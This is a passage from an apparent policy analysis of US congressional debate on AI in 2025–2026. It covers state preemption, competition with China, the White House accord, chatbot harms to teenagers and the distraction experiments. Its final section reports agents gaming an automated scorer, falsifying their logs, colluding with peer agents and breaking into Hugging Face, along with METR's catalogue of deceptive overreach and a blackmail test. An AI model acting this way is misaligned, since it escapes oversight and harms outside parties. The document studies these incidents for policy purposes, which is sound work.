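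Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat and also a Californian, called the order unconstitutional. She did not defend every state law, and recalled that California's members of Congress had supported their governor's veto of one that went too far. But she objected to Washington stopping states from protecting people "while here in Congress, we do nothing". She added that 36 state attorneys general from both parties had written to oppose hasty preemption, and that Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, had said an executive order could not override state legislation.

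*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's implementation of SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. Lofgren sees that influence as a benefit of letting states experiment, but to someone who shares Kratsios's view, it means that one legislature can set policy for an industry on which national security depends.

### Beall's two races, June 2025

On June 25, 2025, while the Senate was arguing over the moratorium, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Its members came to talk about beating China. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation". Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, said that China was trying to dominate AGI and would use it to "surveil and suppress us at every turn".

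Beall said the country was in two races. One was a commercial race with China for an economic, military and diplomatic edge, which he thought America could win. The other was a race to superintelligence, which set all of humanity against time and its own creation. He thought nobody could win that race and the aim should be to survive it.

To win the commercial race, he wanted the government to stop Chinese military researchers from buying or stealing American technology, remove rules that delay the use of AI by soldiers and spies, and sell American systems to allies before Beijing could sell them its own. On superintelligence, he wanted a narrow dialogue with China and perhaps a treaty, if each side could check that the other was complying.

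This distinction was convenient for members of Congress. Someone who has spent years warning about Beijing can't easily say that American companies should slow down, because it sounds like giving in. After Beall's testimony, the same member could vote for tighter controls on chip exports and also ask about loss of control, treating both as ways to protect the country. Krishnamoorthi did something similar. After warning about Chinese dominance, he said, in substance, that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until we know it's safe, and he announced a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values.

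Other members raised both worries. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems and leave every country to deal with the result. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, suggested an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues.

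But the commercial race and the superintelligence race depend on the same chips, engineers and money. The resources that produce a better coding assistant also produce the model that comes after it, and revenue from the assistant pays for the next training run. A government that speeds up the commercial race will also speed up the superintelligence race unless it sets a limit between them, such as a level of capability that no company may pass without showing that it can keep control. Beall's distinction makes such a limit more appealing but doesn't establish where it should be.

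Dusty Johnson told the witnesses that safety and speed seemed to be "conflicting values", and asked whether focusing on one would mean the country lost the other. Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, was more worried about moving too slowly. He feared that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that might happen.

### Does slowing at home raise or lower the total risk?

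Somebody, anywhere, could lose control of a very capable AI system. An authoritarian government could also get such a system first and use it against everyone else. If American companies slow down to work on safety, they reduce the first danger in their own laboratories but may increase the second.

Suppose American laboratories are nine months ahead and Chinese laboratories keep a steady pace. If the Americans stop for six months to work on alignment, they still build the dangerous kind of system first, with six more months of safety work done. If they stop for twelve, a Chinese laboratory builds it three months before they do, and everyone's safety depends on how careful that laboratory was. This is why Dario Amodei argued in September 2026 that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead.

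A pause would have a different result if Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, as Beall's complaint about bought and stolen technology implies. To take invented numbers, if Chinese laboratories advanced at only two-thirds of their usual speed when they had nothing new to copy, they would need thirteen and a half months to close a nine-month gap, so a twelve-month pause would leave the Americans slightly ahead. Witnesses and senators seldom discussed how much Chinese progress depends on American progress.

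Being first may also protect people less than advocates of speed assume. If an American laboratory builds a safe superintelligence in March and a Chinese laboratory builds an unsafe one in September, the world still has an unsafe superintelligence. The American lead helps only if the Americans can use those six months to prevent the later system, defend against it, or teach its makers how to control it. Tokuda's question was about this scenario.

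At the *Rogue AI* hearing on September 30, 2026, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Mahnken had told the House in 2025 that he suspected China wasn't having a similar conversation about the risks. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, found this implausible. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that he asked why a country that severely restricts the internet and social media would suddenly let rogue AI agents "go crazy" in its tightly controlled economy.

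Gallego's point is a good reason to doubt that Beijing is indifferent to losing control. China had also signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, in which governments acknowledged the risk of AI systems that do not follow human intent, so Mahnken's suspicion was too strong. But a government that wants control may not have it, because nobody in either country can reliably read a model's goals the way censors can read a post before deleting it. A government could also be strict about the chatbots its citizens use and reckless in a military laboratory. Gallego gives reason to think China might accept limits, but Ernst may still be right that it would not adopt them merely because the US had.

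Kratsios told the House that the US had a comfortable lead in 2020 and that the gap had begun to close significantly by 2024. He gave no figure in months, and he had a political reason to date the decline to the previous administration. People who favor speed tend to treat a small lead as proof that the US must not slow down. They are right about slowing down unilaterally, but a small lead also means that speed is unlikely to keep China far behind for long, which makes an agreement with China more valuable.

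Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, told the September hearing that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". He worried that slowing down would put the US at a disadvantage if China did not impose similar limits. The dilemma depends on China's response, because neither country would lose its place if both slowed down and each could verify that the other had. People who think a US slowdown would lower the total risk usually expect either that a verifiable agreement is possible or that the US lead will last until it is.

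Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, both of which inspectors could in principle measure. They would have a harder time telling what a data center was computing, and they could not tell from a chip count whether the resulting model was aligned. Chip counts would also mean less each year as algorithms improved, as Sam Altman had told senators in 2023.

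Much of this dispute is about a pause, and most of the rules before Congress would not impose one. Ernst herself wanted the US to keep developing AI while strengthening safeguards. A week earlier, on September 23, California Democrat Ro Khanna had led a House panel on AI governance ahead of a meeting between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping. Revell (2026) reports in *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel* that Miriam Vogel, who heads the nonprofit EqualAI, called for governance of AI systems from design through use. She cited simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents had grown into crises.

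If Vogel is right that good governance doesn't slow companies down, competition with China is no reason to oppose rules that require it. The claim is more plausible for monitoring and incident reports than for a rule that can hold a model back for months. Catching a dangerous fault before release may even save a company time, since a public disaster would delay it longer. But a test that never delays a release probably isn't blocking any models, so a senator who wants the power to block them should expect some delay and argue that it is worth it.

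### The Joint Commitment of September 29, 2026

The White House offered a way to have safeguards without a law. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The document is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that companies should set up:

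- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems it found;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

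The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to Roll Call, the text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later.

This framework has real advantages for people who fear that early rules lock in mistakes. Engineers can change a foolish standard in weeks, and because the main American rivals signed together, none of them gives up an advantage by complying. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the framework a positive step in many ways, though one that left questions about frontier AI unanswered. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, thought the process might lead to a form of certification like the international standards for quality management.

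Nobody has clear power to enforce the agreement. It creates no new legal requirements, and Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with trouble. Those agencies can pursue criminals and spies, but they have no obvious authority over a company that skips an audit.

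He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices and is probably the federal agency best placed to enforce the accord. A company that publicly promises outside audits but does not carry them out may be deceiving its customers. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified on September 30, listed federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive practices among the existing ways to hold AI companies accountable. Using those laws to enforce the accord would require a regulator willing to bring the case and a court that treated a statement of principles as a promise to customers.

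Inside a company, the board committee is responsible for enforcement, and Helen Toner's testimony about her time on OpenAI's board gives reason for caution about that arrangement. Schatz raised the same worry about companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history". Asked why the public should trust them to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." He also said that it was very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models, which seems at odds with an accord that calls for outside evaluators. METR had done so at OpenAI that summer, by invitation.

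The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei stressed it was only "a start" and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted legal liability and regulation instead because he thought competition between the companies was driving unsafe decisions.

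The accord also weakens one argument for keeping it voluntary, that the audits themselves would hand the lead to China. Six companies that compete with China agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, and the president, who wants to win the race, signed too. They evidently did not think these steps would make the United States lose. A law requiring the same steps would slow American developers only through added government paperwork and delays, or by making companies take steps they would otherwise have skipped. Cruz and Johnson can still object that officials would write the law badly or that Congress could not update it.

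### Evidence that would help settle the dispute

Several of these disagreements are about measurable facts. By the autumn of 2026, SB 53 had been law for about a year, and California could find out how many working hours each developer had spent complying with it and whether it had delayed any release. If the hours and delays were small, the complaint about burdens would be much weaker for frontier models, but not for the chatbot rules that reach small companies.

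The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests models, could measure the American lead. Obernolte praised its 2025 report on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. If the center ran the same tests on the best American and Chinese models every few months, it could report how long each Chinese model took to match an American one. Testing public models would give only a rough estimate, because both countries may have better models that they have not released.

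The same series would show what happens when an American company slows down, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it held back work on its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns. If Chinese models closed the gap faster than usual after delays like that one, Ernst's fear would look justified. If they slowed down too, part of their progress depended on copying American models, and a pause would set the United States back less than she thinks. One delay at one company proves little, since its American rivals kept going and Chinese laboratories could copy them instead.

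Evidence about China's conduct is harder to get. It would help to know whether Chinese authorities have ever stopped a powerful model because its developer could not control it, and whether their rules reach military projects. Ways to verify a treaty are easier to study because the US can begin without China's permission. One team could hide a large training run in American data centers, and another could try to find it using only the access a treaty might allow.

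## The case for putting present harms first

Witnesses who warned about loss of control or about China were asking Congress to act on predictions. Others described people whom AI had already harmed, through discrimination, fraud, surveillance and chatbots that talked to children about suicide. They wanted lawmakers to deal with those harms first, or at least not to neglect them while preparing for systems that nobody had built.

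### Harms that have already happened

On September 17, 2025, Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the Center for Technology Innovation at the Brookings Institution, testified to a House Oversight subcommittee about the future of AI. *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2025) describes a tool that a local government used to screen reports of child neglect. The tool disproportionately flagged Black families for mandatory investigations, and social workers disagreed with its risk ratings a third of the time. She also described scammers who clone a relative's voice to take older people's savings. In Massachusetts, a student loan company had just agreed to a $2.5 million settlement over an automated lending model that allegedly disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and noncitizen students.

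Surveillance has known victims too. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) mentions Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

Each of these cases has a victim and someone to hold responsible, so a court or regulator can examine it without having to predict future harm. Turner Lee pointed out that fair housing and equal credit laws already forbid discrimination by a computer program. Much of what she wanted was therefore enforcement by federal agencies with enough money and expertise. She also wanted a federal privacy law.

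She was skeptical about AGI and cited a survey in which more than three quarters of responding members of an AI research association doubted that current methods would lead to it. That survey dates from early 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and is a poor guide to the risks of late 2026. But her main argument doesn't depend on the survey, because a bad neglect-screening tool harms families whether or not AGI ever arrives.

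Some critics go further and say that talk of extinction helps companies avoid responsibility. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. A company that supports strict rules for a future system looks responsible now but doesn't have to follow those rules until later. Sam Altman's 2023 proposal fits this description fairly well, because he wanted licenses for models approaching AGI, not for models people were already using.

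Companies do resist duties on their current products. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that Google was pushing for loopholes in state chatbot laws while helping to write them. That is ordinary lobbying, though, and it did not depend on fear of extinction. The charge also fits poorly with Anthropic's 2026 request for a government power to block unsafe frontier models, which could apply to the company's own next release.

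### Mitchell's argument that the solutions overlap

Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, testified alongside former OpenAI insiders in September 2024. In her *Written Testimony* (Mitchell, 2024), she acknowledged the divide between people worried about current harms and people worried about existential risk, but wrote that "the solutions are largely the same".

Mitchell argued that developers could predict much of a model's behavior from its training data. In 2015 she showed an AI system photographs of an oil depot explosion that had wounded dozens of people, and the system commented on how great it was. Its training data had been full of cheerful descriptions. Similarly, if the data include pictures of children, the model can probably generate pictures of children. She thought a model was most likely to activate weapons while lying about it if its training data contained something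 similar.

She proposed that researchers change the training data under controlled conditions, measure how the model's behavior changes, and repeat the test as models grow. The results would help predict both discrimination and catastrophe. She asked the government to fund this research and to require companies to document their data and their study of foreseeable harms. She also suggested that rules specify what a company must show, such as equal performance across racial groups, and let the company choose the method.

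Mitchell is right about much of what Congress can require, because audits, documentation and whistleblower protections would help with both a biased hiring program and a dangerous frontier model. Her argument is weaker on the central problem of alignment. Yoshua Bengio worried that a system might protect itself, even without an example to copy, because survival helps with almost any goal. William Saunders, at the same hearing as Mitchell, worried about training that rewards a model for appearing to behave well. Inspecting the data would not reliably reveal either problem. Mitchell herself noted that researchers disagree about whether models can produce things unlike anything in their data.

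### The chatbot hearing of September 16, 2025

The day before Turner Lee testified, Josh Hawley chaired a hearing of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. Three parents testified under oath, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14. She said he had spent his last months on Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters, talking to chatbots that presented themselves as romantic partners and a licensed psychotherapist. When he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him to seek help from a person. Matthew Raine's son Adam, who was 16, began using ChatGPT for homework and died by suicide in April 2025. Raine said that over six months ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had, and had discouraged him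 from letting his family see the warning signs.

A Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe said her teenage son was living in a residential treatment center. She told the senators that a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged him to hurt himself and said that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time.

All three parents were suing the companies, and no company testified to dispute their accounts. Hawley said he had invited several, and had asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta to come or send someone. The best independent support came from Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology. His group had tested chatbots with Stanford Medicine, using accounts that posed as teenagers. Even when a message contained an obvious reference to suicide, Meta's assistant gave appropriate help in only about one in five conversations.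 The results of a test like this don't depend on what else was happening in a particular child's life, but they can't show how many children chatbots have harmed.

None of the witnesses used the word "alignment" in their opening statements, but their accounts bear on it. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association said companies design chatbots to agree with users about almost everything. If OpenAI wanted a good tutor but rewarded answers that users liked, ChatGPT's behavior toward Adam resembles that of the cleaning robot that covers its lens. Garcia believed instead that the companies had deliberately built products to make children emotionally dependent. If so, the chatbots were doing roughly what their makers wanted, and better alignment with those makers would not have protected her son.

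The parents' requests resembled those of the researchers who feared loss of control. Doe asked for safety testing and outside certification before release. Raine said OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model his son used, into one week. He wanted OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw it, much as Stuart Russell had wanted regulators to remove systems that misbehave. Garcia told the senators that Character.AI's maker was withholding her son's last messages as trade secrets. She needed access to the company's records for the same reason that former employees wanted auditors to have access to such records.

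### What followed from the hearing

Just before the hearing, OpenAI promised to try to detect users who were minors and to let parents set hours when a teenager could not use ChatGPT, according to FOX 13's *Parents testify before Congress about the danger of artificial intelligence*. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to senators after the hearing, Raine (2025) cited a *Washington Post* column whose author had broken the new parental controls in minutes. Meta and Character.AI's maker also said they were redesigning their chatbots to make them safer, according to NPR's *Their teenage sons died by suicide* (2025).

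In October 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18. Chatbots would have to tell users of every age that they are not human and have no professional credentials. The bill would also make it a crime for a company to knowingly or recklessly give minors a chatbot that engages in sexually explicit conduct or urges them to harm themselves. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, reports that the Judiciary Committee approved the bill on April 30, 2026, while parents watched. Fox News reported that the vote was 22–0 and that Hawley complained of a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". The bill then awaited action by the full Senate, according to the law firm Covington.

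The hearing seems to have helped prompt the bill, since its sponsors introduced it a month later and repeatedly thanked the parents. But the families' lawsuits were already attracting attention, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots five days before the hearing.

Even people who want to protect children disagree about how to do it. Civil liberties and privacy groups called the GUARD Act's language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill*. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argued that many bills copy methods that failed on social media, such as age checks and blanket bans, and preferred parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The House passed a package of online safety bills for children in June 2026, and a Senate committee then advanced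 four different proposals, some on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators called the House package "toothless".

### Experiments on whether one fear displaces another

If talk of extinction distracts from present harms, people who read about AI wiping out humanity should worry less about bias, false information and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

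Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to four groups. One read five news items about existential threats from AI, another read about immediate harms, another read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines, in points on each scale.

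| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

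The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, and most of the estimates for immediate harm also rose. The exception was the 0.42-point drop in Study 2, as the distraction theory predicts. That drop narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. People in every group of that study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

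This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about present harms, at least in the short run. A separate test of messages on 1,063 people also suggests that people care about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and that messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group.

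### Why committee time may behave differently

A congressional committee has limited time for hearings, so an afternoon its chair gives to superintelligence is not available for lending discrimination. Staff, witnesses' speaking time and, above all, time for floor votes are also limited. A person, by contrast, can become more worried about both problems at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, therefore treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals that leaves the effect on institutions open.

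The early hearings give the distraction theory little support. When Altman testified in May 2023, senators spent far more time on elections, jobs and copyright than on alignment. Brookings' *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023) found widespread agreement that day about false information, biased decisions, lost privacy and lost jobs. Present harms also led to a federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which Turner Lee praised. The law criminalizes sharing explicit images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them.

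One experiment did use real lawmakers. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information, and some only described the think tank. The stories and expert information were about either technological competition or ethics. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting who clicked on links and who registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent, a difference too small to show that stories work better. Legislators responded as much to messages about ethics as to those about technological competition.

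That result helps explain why bereaved parents could move a committee, since stories about harm evidently get lawmakers' attention. It also suggests researchers with technical evidence were not at a great disadvantage. But clicking on a link is very different from voting for a bill, and none of the emails was about extinction. The experiment therefore can't show whether a lawmaker who becomes interested in loss of control spends less time on discrimination.

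Arguments for economic growth and competition with other countries, such as those of Ted Cruz and Michael Kratsios, may have done more than Bengio's to displace concern about present harms. *Looking through a policy window*, a study of the federal AI agenda, found that advocates of AI ethics had won remarkable attention in policy debates but only partial success in shaping policy. The government had added their concerns to a traditional strategy built around growth and competition.

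Crowding out became more plausible in September 2026, when alarm about AI rose shortly before an election. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the midterms. If Senate leaders had found a few days for AI, a catastrophic-risk bill and the GUARD Act would have competed for them. Counting the hearings, staff and floor time devoted to each subject before and after the Hugging Face incident would test for crowding out better than another survey.

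### Where the two camps joined, and where they still part

Hawley and Blumenthal worked on both sets of concerns. They led the 2023 hearings where Altman, Bengio and Russell testified, and later wrote the GUARD Act together. In September 2026 they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Hawley distrusted the companies' motives on both subjects. After the chatbot hearing, IAPP's *Age, content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots* reported that children's advocates and AI safety groups were finding more common ground, and both wanted companies to test their products.

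Their priorities still lead them to write different rules, so a senator with time for only one bill has to choose between them. A bill about catastrophe usually covers the few companies that build frontier models, and it may apply while a developer is still using a model internally. A bill about children has to cover any company with a popular chatbot, however small, but it does little about a model that only engineers can use.

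They disagree more sharply about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Turner Lee told Congress that a moratorium on state AI laws would have been disastrous. By her count, 38 states had enacted more than 100 AI measures between January and the summer of 2025. Torney also asked senators to protect states' power to make their own AI policies. Yet federal bills on catastrophic risk have offered preemption as part of a compromise. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm.

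Someone who fears extinction might accept that trade, because a national power to stop a dangerous model could matter more to them than any state's chatbot rule. Someone trying to prevent discrimination could lose protection already in force and gain protection against a different harm. Safety groups have not accepted every such trade. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one group objected that a House draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, did too little about advanced AI while suspending state laws for three years.

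The protections lost in the trade would depend on which state laws a bill overrides. Even supporters of preemption have made an exception for child safety. President Trump's December 2025 order told White House officials to draft a recommendation for a federal law, but not to propose overriding state child safety laws. The order made no such exception for state laws that would protect people like the families and borrowers in Turner Lee's testimony from discrimination by AI.

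## Evidence of misalignment presented to Congress

Parents and civil rights advocates could tell Congress about people AI had already harmed, but in 2023 the researchers who warned about misalignment had little to offer except arguments and analogies. By 2025 they could cite laboratory tests, and by September 2026 they were describing AI agents that had broken into other organizations' computers. Over those three years, the evidence about what models do became much stronger, while the evidence about why they do it improved less.

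### Arguments and analogies in 2023

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had only a few observations to offer the Senate in July 2023, such as the Sydney chatbot's behavior and a weakness in Go programs. They inferred from these and from general reasoning about goals that a far more capable system might pursue something its makers did not intend and resist attempts to stop it, behavior that had until then appeared only in thought experiments.

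At the closed Senate forum that December, Bourgon argued that the coming general AI systems would be different and that the approach of the past fifty years would not work for them. If he was right, the absence of past disasters gave little reassurance about these systems, but the odd behavior of a 2023 chatbot was also weak evidence about them, because it came from a kind of system he thought would soon be out of date.

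Direct testing had barely begun. The team at the Alignment Research Center that had tested GPT-4 later became METR, whose president testified in 2026.

### Laboratory tests in 2025

At the June 2025 House hearing on competition with China, Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* that he said showed "the last of humankind fighting a rogue AI army" (U.S. Congress, 2025). The clip was no better as evidence than the *Terminator* questions of 2016, but this time a witness, Jack Clark of Anthropic, also said that his company's own model had resorted to blackmail in a test.

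In tests like this, researchers observe what a model writes in a staged situation and infer that it might also act against people in real work. That inference is a large one, because the testers have made blackmail an obvious move and the model may simply be continuing a familiar plot. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that METR did not put much weight on artificial demonstrations of misalignment when it assessed leading companies' models in early 2026.

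The tests partly filled a gap that Bengio had conceded in 2023, because they reproduced a simple version of the danger in a laboratory. In October 2025, however, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's released models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

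### METR's 44 incidents

In February and March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected them to become substantially better at this within months.

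As evidence on motive, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its job, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Twenty-five of the cases involved both. In five of the 44, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had used it.

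The catalogue is better evidence than the blackmail test because METR left out evaluations designed to provoke misbehavior, and it believes most of the 24 cases from public sources happened in real use. But the catalogue can't show how often agents misbehave. METR chose 18 cases from its own capability tests because they were interesting, out of more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from OpenAI, which may mean only that Anthropic publishes more. Seven came from the report on Claude Opus 4.7, the same model METR used to grade the incidents' severity.

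METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

The companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without a public announcement. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with them affected some of its decisions, including which redactions to contest.

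### The Hugging Face incident

On July 11, 2026, an autonomous AI system attacked Hugging Face, which runs the leading online library of AI models, tools and datasets. Ten days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish on their own.

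Chris Painter, METR's president, later gave senators the main figures, which Liu reported. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in an evaluation of their hacking skills and meant them to work separately. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the breach.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices in July and August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), puts the number of agents launched in the tens of thousands, perhaps because it counts more of the experiment, but agrees with Painter's other figures. By Painter's count, about 7 percent of the agents joined the attack. That understates how readily they joined, since most agents never used the board. Among 533 agents that had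 been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly took part.

Many of the agents on the board had received tasks that unintended flaws in the test made impossible. They looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also expected the scorer to read the records of their actions and reject improper solutions, so they spent days researching how to disguise or alter those records. They broke into Hugging Face partly to get around this check, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set it up.

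Models like these write out their reasoning as they work, and investigators can read it. In their reasoning, the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They joined because the research would help others on the board, and they seemed generally inclined to help their "peers". At least 20 percent of the agents in the investigators' dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7 percent succeeded in falsifying some entries. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests, though they could not rule out having missed better ones. Whenever the agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the scorer, not people.

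The investigators had six days on site. They received about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them, though they said these agents were often unreliable. They could not run the main model involved. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, but the investigators wrote that they had disclosed any redaction important to their conclusions. The agreed questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents involved would have done something worse, or how the behavior had arisen in training. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May, and their intrusion into the company's systems continued after the period the investigators examined.

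### The letters to OpenAI

Senator Maria Cantwell raised the breach at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing the week after OpenAI disclosed it. According to the committee, she discussed the need for a strong federal testing system with Asad Ramzanali, who works on AI policy at Vanderbilt University.

OpenAI revealed more in August, when it spoke about the message boards at a security conference. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that members of Congress were demanding urgent action to understand what had happened and prevent a recurrence. House Democrats led by Greg Casar pressed the company in their August and October letters.

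Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman on September 9 and gave him until September 24 to respond, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the same week and gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions. He also requested records of the company's policies and of how it handled rogue AI activity, The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reported.

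Hawley's main charge was that OpenAI was "reckless" not to take more drastic action once its researchers knew the agents were misbehaving, according to Curi. He also complained that OpenAI's own report on the incident had "redacted many important details". The independent investigators could not settle either complaint because they had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

On September 29, *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) urged the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. The same day, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

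### The hearing of September 30, 2026

The next day, Hawley chaired the hearing before a subcommittee that usually handles disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. He said that Altman had declined an invitation. Five witnesses appeared. Painter (2026) stressed in his written statement that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had actually observed (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

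Painter's most important testimony to senators was that the agents had found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. He said the breach was "actually just an offshoot" of that more ambitious effort. According to his colleagues' report, the agents' stated aim was only to fool an automated scorer, though a senator could easily have understood Painter to mean that they were hiding from OpenAI's staff. But a record altered to fool a scorer will also mislead a person who reads it.

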